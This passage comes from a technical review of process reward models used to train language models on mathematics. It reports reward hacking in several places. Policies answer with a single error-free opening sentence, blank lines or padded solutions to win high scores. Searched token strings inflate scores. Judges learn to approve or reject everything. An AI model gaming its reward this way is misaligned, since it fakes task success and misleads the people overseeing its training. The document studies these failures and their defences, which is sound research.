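Beam search falls somewhere between them. A simplified version samples four candidates for each step and keeps the one the PRM scores highest. Each choice adds $\log 4 - 3/4 = 0.64$ to the divergence, so a ten-step solution reaches 6.4, about as much as best-of-1,600, but the search generates only as much text as four full solutions. It can make a solution up to $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as likely, which is enough to make the one-in-a-million exploit a realistic outcome. Real beam search keeps several partial solutions,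 and tied scores weaken the selection, so these figures are only a guide. Gao and colleagues list beam search among the methods they didn't study.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, compared best-of-N with a tree search made of several separate beam searches. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the tree search beat majority voting by 6.9 percentage points and best-of-N by 2.8. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the leads were 4.4 and 1.5 points. The tree search lost its advantage with larger policies. This could be due to over-optimisation, or to stronger policies leaving the PRM less room to improve the results.

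### Editing solutions to test the PRM

Tiwari and colleagues tested two open PRMs by editing questions or solutions and recording how the scores changed. Some edits kept the meaning, such as rephrasing a step. Others should have lowered the score, such as changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution. GPT-4o wrote the edits, with automatic checks and some manual review. The team used the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is meant to detect the first error. They used the last step score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, which estimates the chance of success.

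| Edit | Mean change, Qwen PRM | Mean change, Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add unnecessary words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

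Both PRMs were correctly insensitive to changes of wording, but they responded inconsistently to broken logic. When assumptions were inserted, many of the Qwen PRM's scores fell by the full 1.0, while many others hardly changed.

The results for unrelated questions are hard to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork PRM reliably penalised the mismatch, with scores typically falling by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly missed it, but their averages, shown above, suggest the opposite.

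They conclude that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for the Qwen PRM, which reacted strongly to changed numbers and usually to false assumptions. Some of the edits are also weaker tests than they seem. In the published example of an unsupported assumption, the added sentence states that two numbers are greater than 20 before continuing the calculation. If the calculation doesn't use that assumption, adding it should do little to lower the score from a PRM that estimates the chance of a right answer.

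Tiwari and colleagues also used an automated search to find token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked very well against the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, including on problems not used in the search, but had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter version. On the Qwen PRM, the longest strings lowered the average score, which the researchers attribute to scoring each solution by its lowest step score. A PRM's resistance to this search did not predict what happened in training.

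### Training against the same PRMs

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using PRM scores as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the exam's 30 problems. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions.

When the policy was trained against the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every question with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and stopped. Like the empty answers in the PURE experiments, this sentence contains no error, and scoring by the minimum didn't prevent the collapse. Once every rollout in a group is the same sentence, all the advantages are zero, so the reward provides no gradient to change the policy.

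To find out what the policy had learned from the Skywork PRM, the team rephrased its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it hadn't trained on. Rephrasing keeps the mathematics and changes the style, so any drop in score should come from style. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was therefore

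$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

The other 57% is whatever survives rephrasing, which may be better reasoning but could also include a longer derivation, an impressive but irrelevant method, or a confident wrong answer. The control is also imperfect, since the earlier test showing that rephrasing barely affects ordinary solutions used the larger Skywork PRM. Still, the drop of 0.169 is much bigger than the 0.02 in that test, so the policy had very probably learned a style that the PRM overrates.

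The choice of policy and problems made hacking likely. A small model solves almost no AIME problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain a correct solution. In the other groups, a perfect answer check would give every rollout the same reward, while a PRM would still score some wrong solutions higher than others. The experiment also had no outcome-reward run for comparison. It shows that a policy can reach near-perfect PRM scores while learning almost nothing, but it doesn't show how often this happens. In the PURE experiments, with stronger policies and easier problems, accuracy rose substantially before the policy began to exploit the PRM.

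### A PRM trained without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM with no step labels and no known answers. They started from the solutions in PRM800K, threw away the human labels, and used a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to judge where the first error might be. For each candidate position $j$, they wrote a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after step $j$, then measured how probable the language model found those signs:

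$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+.$$

If no step is wrong, every step gets a plus sign and the first term drops out. If the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 after each of the first two lines of solution A to the pencil question, and 0.2 after the third, which has the bad division, then the probability that the third line is the first error is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.65$, compared with 0.16 for no error.

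The method scores about 13 solutions together in one long text, so the model can use the earlier solutions and their signs as examples. Reinforcement learning then trains the PRM to choose first-error positions with a high joint score. The PRM could exploit this score too, because it became very high if the PRM placed every solution's first error in step one or marked no errors at all. The team added a penalty for batches in which more than roughly three-quarters of the solutions fall into these two categories.

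The resulting PRM isn't especially good at finding errors. Its average F1 on *ProcessBench* is about 48, compared with about 37 for the same language model judging solutions one at a time and 73.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. At choosing the best of eight solutions, it does about as well as the supervised PRMs, which all averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a second PRM on the human labels, using the same model and the same solutions. They then used each PRM to train three policies on MATH problems with PURE, the method based on the lowest step score. The table shows average accuracy across MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. An asterisk means at least one run collapsed, so the figure comes from the last checkpoint before the collapse. In the columns marked "+ answers", the reward also included answer checks on a tenth of the problems.

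| Policy | Answer check only | Supervised PRM | Supervised PRM + answers | Unsupervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM + answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | collapsed | 47.2%* | 48.6%* | 48.2%* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | collapsed | collapsed | 54.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 46.5%* | 47.3% | 47.2% |

The PRM without labels gave slightly better policies than the answer check in all three cases. Its largest lead was 4 points, on the smallest model. Differences of about a point are within the variation between runs. On the smallest model, the lead of the PRM without labels over the supervised PRM comes mostly from Minerva Math, and the supervised PRM was 1.2 points ahead on MATH-500.

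The difference in stability is much clearer. Both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed all 532 training iterations with the unsupervised PRM and showed no sign of hacking. With the supervised PRM, the 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed within 50 iterations and the smaller policy after several hundred. The general Qwen2.5-7B model exploited both PRMs, the supervised one at around iteration 30 and the unsupervised one at around iteration 100.

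With the supervised PRM, policies ended up writing a blank line or a few characters, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a single correct opening step and stopped without answering the question. Asked to solve an equation with two fractions, it wrote that it would cross-multiply, repeated the equation, and scored 0.98. These two behaviours are the zero-step and one-step solutions from the PURE experiments.

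To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM by ordinary supervised learning, using the unsupervised PRM's verdicts as labels. The policy trained against it didn't return to blank answers. It learned to put its whole solution into one long step, and the answer in the published example is correct. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend on the labels rather than the training algorithm. They don't know why the human labels lead to a PRM that approves blank answers, and they ran this test on only one policy.

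The unsupervised PRM's modest *ProcessBench* score was therefore a poor guide to its value in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result that a policy can learn more slowly from a more accurate reward model if that model gives the starting policy's outputs nearly equal scores, because this makes the gradient small. The theorem concerns learning speed in a simplified setting and doesn't explain why one PRM resists hacking longer than another.

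### Penalties, early stopping and ensembles

A KL penalty is the usual first defence, but the evidence on it conflicts. Gao and colleagues found that it only made the policy stop sooner along the same curve. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may take longer to reach that distance.

A typical KL penalty is too small to stop a collapse. Suppose a policy always writes one fixed sentence that the reference model would write once in a million answers. Its KL divergence is $\log 10^6 = 13.8$. With a coefficient of 0.001, the value in the unsupervised-PRM runs, the penalty is 0.014, far less than the 0.7 gained by raising the reward from 0.3 to 1.0. A coefficient of 0.1 would make the penalty 1.4, enough to outweigh that gain, but it would discourage a useful change of the same size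 just as strongly. In the runs that summed raw step scores, even 0.1 failed because the reward could grow without limit.

Early stopping keeps whatever the policy gained before the peak, but the PRM's score alone can't identify that peak. Sudden collapses can be detected by other signs. In the runs by Gadetsky and colleagues, the reward and the KL divergence jumped while the responses became much shorter, and a program can detect all of these changes without known answers. A gradual drift towards a style the PRM overrates may not produce such signs, so detecting it requires checked answers. Early stopping also can't help a run that never improves. One supervised-PRM policy collapsed before the first checkpoint at iteration 50, and the policy trained against the Skywork PRM had almost no accuracy at any point.

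An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. If the models' errors are independent, averaging four of them cuts the error variance to a quarter. In the earlier example, where half of an apparent gain was real, that would raise the real share to 80%. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the models share. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation of preference models, but there is no comparable evidence for PRMs.

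Tiwari and colleagues suggest ensembles of PRMs because their two PRMs failed in different ways, but they didn't test the idea. An ensemble looks promising for the empty opening sentence. The Qwen PRM scored that sentence at 1.0 because it contains no error, but a PRM that estimates the chance of success should score it about the same as the bare question, which is low for a hard problem. Taking the lower of the two scores would remove most of the reward. However, training could still push the policy towards text that both PRMs overrate, and correct steps on hard problems would also be penalised because their estimated chance of success is low.

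### Judges that write an analysis first

Most PRMs read a step and output a number. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that writes an analysis of the step before giving a verdict. They used reinforcement learning to train the judge, not the model that solves the problems. The judge earned a reward of 1 if its verdict matched a Monte Carlo label and 0 otherwise. To make the labels, they sampled 16 completions from each point in a solution. In one version, they labeled a step good if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, was above a threshold.

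They also changed what counts as a step. Because blank lines often separate a sentence from the equation it introduces, they taught the solving model to mark off complete pieces of reasoning instead. This cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average solution from 9.6 steps to 6.0 without lowering its accuracy.

On *ProcessBench*, the best 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.9, while an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels scored 39.7. The next table shows the effects separately, using the labels based on the ratio of success rates.

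| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, supervised learning | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Analysis and verdict, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for about half of the larger model's gain and the written analysis for the other half. For the smaller model, the analysis adds only about 2 points, presumably because a weak model's analysis isn't very useful. The small judge scored 23.1, no better than the classifier, when it was trained to imitate its own successful analyses instead of with reinforcement learning.

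The judge also helped at test time. The solver wrote one piece of reasoning at a time and tried again, up to five times, if the judge rejected it. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 73.3% to 79.0%, compared with 76.7% using the classifier. The method takes a lot of compute. Labelling the data took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics cards, and training the judge took another five.

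These results show that a written analysis can make a judge more accurate on solutions from a policy that isn't being trained against it. Xiong and colleagues used the judge for search and for choosing fine-tuning data, so they didn't test whether a policy trained directly on its verdicts would learn to fool it. *ScalePRM* suggests that one might, because its PRM also wrote out its verdicts, and policies still fooled it by appending a problem they could already solve.

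A judge trained by reinforcement learning can also hack its reward. In *StepWiser*, about 70% of one set of labels were positive, so a judge could get an average reward of 0.7 by approving everything. Xiong and colleagues therefore balanced the positive and negative examples. Without this balancing, the 7-billion-parameter judge became too lenient and its score fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that compares two responses, writes a critique of each, and picks the better one. With only two choices, the model can easily pick the right one for bad reasons. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong general model from Google, gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it picked correctly. The team therefore added a process reward for critiques that resembled those written by people.

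Their first version measured how many of the human critic's points the model had mentioned, so the model learned to list as many criticisms as it could. They switched to an F1 score, which also counts against irrelevant points. Late in long training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. In response, the team instructed the language model that compares the critiques to check for repeated arguments first.

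## When the policy moves away from the reward model's training data

Training changes what the policy writes, which can make a PRM's scores wrong in two ways. The policy may write text unlike the PRM's training data, so the scores become unreliable. Even when the text resembles that data, its label may be out of date, because the chance of finishing a solution correctly depends on which policy finishes it.

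### Unfamiliar text and stale labels

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two problems with a short formula. Let $r(c)$ be the PRM's score for a partial solution $c$, $\mu$ the model that completed solutions to make the labels, and $\pi$ the policy that now writes. Then

$$r(c) - Q^{\pi}(c) = \underbrace{r(c) - Q^{\mu}(c)}_{\text{PRM error}} + \underbrace{Q^{\mu}(c) - Q^{\pi}(c)}_{\text{stale label}},$$

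where $Q^{\mu}(c)$ and $Q^{\pi}(c)$ are the two models' chances of finishing $c$ correctly. Unfamiliar text increases the PRM error. The stale-label term would remain even if the PRM had learned its labels perfectly.

Qiao and colleagues measured both on mathematics problems with images. The PRM's errors centred on zero for new solutions from a dataset in its training mix, but were much larger on Geometry3K, which they had left out of training. They then had a weaker 2-billion-parameter model finish each solution 16 times. The PRM's scores were on average too high compared with that model's success rate, especially on an unfamiliar dataset.

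In reinforcement learning, the policy usually becomes better than the model that made the labels. For example, Monte Carlo labelling might call a step good if any of 8 completions succeeds. If each completion succeeds 5% of the time, the step gets a good label with probability $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%. If training raises the success rate to 30%, that probability rises to 94%, but a PRM trained on the old labels still scores the same step at about 0.34.

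An equal rise in the chance of success from every step would do little harm, since the algorithm compares rollouts with one another, but a change in the steps' ranking does. Suppose the labelling model could finish a problem 40% of the time by trial and error and 10% of the time by algebra, while the trained policy succeeds 45% of the time by trial and error and 80% by algebra. The old labels still score trial and error higher, so the PRM pushes the policy away from algebra, which is now the better method. Qiao and colleagues combine several PRMs and give more weight to the lower scores, which corrects overestimates at test time but wouldn't help here.

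Correctness labels remain valid when the policy changes. The line "4 × 12 = 46" is wrong no matter which policy continues from it, but a PRM that predicts correctness can still misjudge text unlike its training data.

Value labels can avoid going stale in one special case. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang and colleagues consider a policy that exactly maximises the reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $1/\eta$. They prove that

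$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\eta r}\big] = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_*}\big[e^{-\eta r}\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $\pi_*$ is the optimal one, and each average runs over that policy's completions of the same partial solution. If $\pi_0$ succeeds once in eight and $\eta = 2$, then $\pi_*$ succeeds 51% of the time, yet both sides equal 0.29. Labels from the initial policy therefore remain valid for the optimal one. The result doesn't cover the policies in between, and the penalty it assumes is strong. The coefficient is 0.5 at $\eta = 2$, compared with 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*.

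### Long reasoning that corrects itself

Most PRMs were trained on short solutions that go straight from question to answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 first write a long thinking trace, in which they try approaches, notice mistakes and go back. Many labelling schemes assume that models don't recover from mistakes in this way. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) states the assumption that once a step contains an error, every later step inherits it and the final answer is wrong.

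The table shows how this affects a self-correcting solution to the pencil question. The values are illustrative and start from a 60% chance of success.

| Line | No error so far | Correct after repair | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 46 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 46 − 9 = 37 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Wait, 4 × 12 = 48 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.6 |
| 48 − 9 = 39 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 39 ÷ 3 = 13 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.2 |

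Under the "no error so far" rule, a step that corrects an earlier mistake gets the same label as the mistake, so the step scores don't reward the policy for correcting itself. The conditional reward model in *Linking Process to Outcome* has a similar limit, because its estimated chance of success can fall but never rise. Zhang and colleagues consider it a strength that the reward stays low after the first error, but this is reasonable only if the solution never recovers.

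*Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes the rule in the "correct after repair" column, under which a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error and correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. For traces that eventually succeed, *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) has a language model sort the steps between a mistake and its discovery into reflection and incorrect reasoning. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* suggests representing the reasoning as a graph, deleting whatever the writer has retracted, and judging only what remains. In *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score consecutive steps both individually and together, so that one score can cover a mistake and its correction.

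Rewarding repairs could also teach a policy to make mistakes so that it can correct them. If the algorithm adds up correctness scores, making an error and then correcting it adds an extra line with a high score. Progress scores avoid this problem. In the table, the detour scores a total of −0.4 − 0.1 + 0.6 = +0.1, the same as a correct first line.

In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how existing PRMs handle thinking traces. They took 59,000 traces with their final responses, used each PRM to select the 1,000 with the highest average step scores, and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on each selection.

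| How the 1,000 examples were chosen | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| *MATH-SHEPHERD* PRM, 7 billion parameters | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion | 73.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| The same 72-billion PRM, reading only the final response | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| By people | 78.8% | 41.4% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM, 7 billion | 84.8% | 47.5% |

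On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, the oldest PRM did slightly worse than random choice, but the larger Qwen PRM came close to the human selection. Zou and colleagues blame the format of the traces, because the Qwen PRM chose better when given only the final responses. However, it gained just four problems out of 500 on MATH-500 and three out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond.

Their own PRM learns from both traces and responses. Its step labels combine a judgement from GPT-4o, the step's similarity to the previous step, and its similarity to the final response. The formula for the last part compares the tenth step of thinking with the tenth step of the response, which makes little sense for a trace that backtracks. The whole trace also gets a label, which measures how often a policy solves the problem by following the general strategy extracted from the trace.

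Zou and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO. The reward was either the answer check alone or a weighted average of the answer reward and a PRM's score. One of the policies, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, itself writes long thinking traces.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | R1-Distill-7B, MATH-500 | R1-Distill-7B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answers only | 73.6% | 32.7% | 89.6% | 47.1% |
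| With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 74.8% | 32.4% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| With ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 77.2% | 34.9% | 94.8% | 51.6% |

The Qwen PRM helped the policy that writes these traces more than it helped the other one, which suggests that the format of the traces didn't make its scores useless. ReasonFlux-PRM did better still, but its labels came partly from a much stronger judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from matching the format.

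### Harder problems and other subjects

PRMs also lose accuracy as problems get harder. *RL Tango* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's first-error F1 on *ProcessBench* is 70.8 on grade-school problems and 21.0 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. Some of that drop occurs because olympiad mathematics is hard to check. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model prompted to find errors, also falls, from 65.6 to 38.3. The Skywork PRM does better than the general model on the grade-school problems but much worse on the olympiad ones, so its skill at checking easy problems transfers poorly to hard ones.

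Training can itself cause this shift in difficulty. Once the policy solves the easy problems every time, checking the answers gives no training signal for those groups of sampled solutions. The policy still has to learn the harder problems, where the PRM is weakest.

There is less evidence about other subjects. In the table above, adding the Qwen mathematics PRM improved GPQA accuracy for one policy but not the other. Zheng and colleagues describe two attempts at broader coverage. VersaPRM is trained on synthetic reasoning from several subjects, and RetrievalPRM retrieves outside material to ground its scores.

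### Implicit PRMs and PRIME

The direct remedy for both problems is to keep retraining the PRM on the policy's latest rollouts, but those rollouts must first be labelled. One iteration with 256 questions and 4 rollouts each gives 1,024 solutions. At six steps per solution and eight completions per step, Monte Carlo labelling would need about 49,000 more completions before each update.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid step labels altogether. Their method, PRIME, uses an *implicit PRM*, a language model $\pi_\phi$ whose reward for a token is

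$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the token, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. A token gets a positive reward if $\pi_\phi$ assigns it a higher probability than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value used in PRIME, a token with probability 0.5 under $\pi_\phi$ and 0.25 under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gets a reward of about 0.035.

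Adding the rewards of all the tokens gives a score $r_\phi(y)$ for the whole solution. Training needs only the checked answer, $r_o = 1$ or $0$, and minimises the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction:

$$-\,r_o\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(y)\big) - (1-r_o)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\big).$$

This is how one would train an outcome reward model. The reason it also yields step scores, as *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) showed, is that a language model's probabilities for all continuations add up to 1. Take any partial solution $y_{\le t}$ and let the reference model finish it in every possible way. Since $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ equals $\pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the average over those continuations is

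$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\big] = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}\sum_{\text{continuations}}\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid y_{\le t}) = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}.$$

Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ turns the right-hand side into the sum of the token rewards so far. This sum is therefore a value, an optimistic average of the scores that the reference model's continuations would receive. Each token's reward is the change in that value, so an implicit PRM gives progress scores, in the terms used earlier.

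The identity holds for any $\pi_\phi$, even a badly trained one, so it guarantees that the token rewards agree with the whole-solution score but not that the score is right. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that a few sampled solutions constrain only the totals, and many ways of dividing a total among the tokens fit equally well. A model can then reward formatting that happens to accompany right answers.

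Gao and colleagues tested this on *ProcessBench*, whose solutions come from other models and follow other formats. A PRM with 0.6 billion parameters, trained in the ordinary implicit way, had an average F1 of 25.4. The score rose to 39.1 when they trained it on every partial solution in a rollout, labeling each with the rollout's final outcome. These labels require no extra rollouts, since each rollout already completes every partial solution it contains. But the labels estimate the chance of success for the policy that wrote the rollout, so Gao and colleagues retrain the PRM as that policy changes.

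### The PRIME training loop

PRIME starts with three copies of one fine-tuned model, which serve as the policy, the PRM and the reference. Because the PRM and the reference are identical, every token reward is zero at first. In each iteration, the policy writes 4 solutions to each of 256 questions, and a program checks the answers. The algorithm discards questions that are too easy or too hard, computes the token rewards, updates the PRM on the checked answers, and then updates the policy without a KL penalty.

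The advantage of a token adds a process part and an outcome part, each with the other rollouts of the question as its baseline:

$$A_t = \sum_{s\ge t}\big(r_\phi(y_s) - b\big) + \big(r_o(y) - b_o\big),$$

where $b$ is the average token reward in the other rollouts and $b_o$ their average outcome reward. (A discount factor of 1 is assumed here.)

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions, then compared training it with PRIME and training it with the same algorithm using only rewards from checked answers. After 240 steps, average accuracy on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% without, up from 28.8% before this training. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, with all the extra time spent updating the PRM, but PRIME was still about twice as fast overall. The gain in accuracy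 was 3.6 points with PPO but only 1.7 with GRPO.

PRIME's token rewards may help less with credit assignment than one would expect. The rewards from token $t$ onward add up to the score of the finished solution minus the score of the text before $t$, which is already fixed when the policy chooses $t$. So, apart from the baseline $b$, PRIME on average trains the policy on the answer check plus a learned score for the whole solution.

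The team compared two ways of using the implicit PRM that, according to the formulas, differ only in the learned score of the finished solution. Using the PRM's running sum as a baseline averaged 36.6%, and using its token rewards averaged 37.8%. Plain policy-gradient training on checked answers averaged 36.0%.

Cui and colleagues also describe PRIME as potential-based shaping, but its final potential is the learned score instead of zero. Errors in the score can therefore change what the policy learns, which makes it important to keep the PRM accurate.

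### Frozen and updated PRMs

To test whether updating the PRM matters, the team trained a separate implicit PRM, EurusPRM, on 500,000 extra solutions by Llama and Qwen models. They ran PRIME with EurusPRM frozen, with EurusPRM updated, and with the usual PRM, which starts as a copy of the policy. Throughout training, they measured how well each PRM distinguished correct rollouts from incorrect ones.

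The frozen process reward model (PRM) started with high accuracy and steadily lost it during training, while both updated PRMs became more accurate. Stale labels can't explain the decline, because the PRMs were scoring finished solutions, whose labels don't depend on how a policy would complete them. The cause must be the change in the text the policy writes. Training against the updated EurusPRM also produced a better policy than training against the frozen one.

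The best policy came from the PRM that had no training before the run. Cui and colleagues suggest that a PRM suffers less from distribution shift if it starts as a copy of the policy and is trained only on the policy's rollouts. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter policy, PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average accuracies of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%. A bigger PRM did not help, which fits the idea that a PRM's match to the policy's text matters more than its size.

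Another choice is whether to update the reward model before or after it scores a batch. Wang and colleagues, whose reward model judges written critiques, update it first by comparing the latest critiques with human ones where available, then use it to score the rest. PRIME scores first by default. Rescoring after the update made its PRM more accurate, but the policy's training reward stayed about the same.

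PRIME also works on a policy that writes long traces. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 48.9% to 52.0% on five mathematics benchmarks in 330 steps, though there was no answer-only run of the same length for comparison. The extra time fell to about 18%, because writing the long responses took up most of each step.

### Taking the signal from the policy itself

SPRO, the method in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization*, drops the separate PRM and puts the policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place. The cumulative reward up to token $t$ of rollout $i$ is

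$$\tilde R_{i,t} = \sum_{j\le t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,j}\mid y_{i,<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,j}\mid y_{i,<j})}.$$

SPRO subtracts the average of this quantity over all rollouts that are at least $t$ tokens long, and adds the result to GRPO's ordinary outcome advantage. The justification is a theorem that any language model is the optimal policy for some reward function, so the model's probabilities already assign credit to tokens. The theorem does not imply that this reward function favours correct reasoning. SPRO gets information about correctness only from the checked answers.

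The formula is also a KL penalty with its sign reversed, so tokens that training has made more likely earn extra reward. This could speed up learning by reinforcing what the model has already learned from the answer checks, but it reinforces bad habits just as readily.

In an ablation that used the plain log-ratio as the reward and PRIME's way of grouping rewards, accuracy fell from 35.6% at step 120 to 11.4% at step 160. Cumulative rewards delayed the collapse until step 412. Only the full method, which compares tokens at the same position, was still stable at step 596, with 39.9% accuracy.

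After 432 steps, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 36.6% with SPRO, 33.4% with PRIME and 32.3% with GRPO. The paper reports a 12.9% relative gain over GRPO, although an earlier version gave 17.5%. SPRO's responses were about a third shorter than GRPO's, and SPRO matched GRPO's accuracy in 29% of the GPU hours. PRIME's lead over GRPO in this reproduction is only 1.1 points, close to the 1.7 that Cui and colleagues found with the same algorithm.

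### Training a generator and a verifier together

*RL Tango* keeps a separate reward model, the verifier, but trains it by reinforcement learning alongside the policy. The verifier reads a solution, writes a comment and a verdict on each step, then gives a final verdict on the whole solution. It is trained without step-level labels, and its reward depends on the format of its output and on whether the final verdict matches the answer check.

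The policy receives the usual reward for a correct answer, plus $1/K$ for each step the verifier approves and $-1/K$ for each step it rejects, where $K$ is the number of steps. The policy gets three updates for each verifier update. With GRPO, the weight on the step rewards starts at 0.1 and shrinks to 0.001 to limit reward hacking, so the verifier mainly guides early training.

Most solutions were wrong early in training, so the verifier soon learned to reject everything, much as the *StepWiser* judge became too lenient when most of its labels were positive. The developers therefore scaled the verifier's advantages by the inverse square root of each class's frequency. If 90% of solutions are wrong, a correct one counts three times as much as a wrong one.

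With a 7-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after 200 steps was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO on checked answers alone. On four benchmarks outside mathematics, covering skills such as logic and table reading, the averages were 61.1% and 57.6%. The verifier had an average F1 of 43.9 on *ProcessBench*. It scored higher than the Skywork PRM on olympiad problems, with 36.3 on Omni-MATH, but lower on grade-school problems.

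A smaller experiment froze either the verifier or the policy and trained the other. The task was to join the last letters of a list of words, and a program can label every step of this task. With a frozen verifier, the policy made no progress for 20 steps and finished below plain GRPO. With a frozen policy, the verifier soon stopped improving. The frozen verifier gave inaccurate feedback from the start, so the first result shows the harm done by a poor verifier and is weaker evidence that a good one needs retraining as the policy changes.

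The developers also argue that the verifier's randomness protects against hacking, since the same solution can get different verdicts. But this variation averages out over many rollouts. If the verifier approves a bad solution 80% of the time, training will still favour it.

### Costs and limits of retraining

The SPRO paper criticizes PRIME for needing memory for a second model during training. Cui and colleagues report that PRIME needs no extra GPU memory, because their software moves the other models to CPU memory while the PRM trains, but the second model still requires extra computation.

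VinePPO avoids stale labels by making fresh Monte Carlo estimates of values from new completions sampled from the current policy, but this takes much longer. In a comparison by Cui and colleagues on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, VinePPO took 13.9 hours to run 96 steps and reached 18.4% accuracy, while PRIME took 1.2 hours and reached 18.8%.

Retraining the reward model also changes its scores, so the same solution can earn 0.6 before retraining and 0.4 afterward. A rising average score therefore no longer means that the policy is improving, and the only way to tell is to check its answers for correctness.

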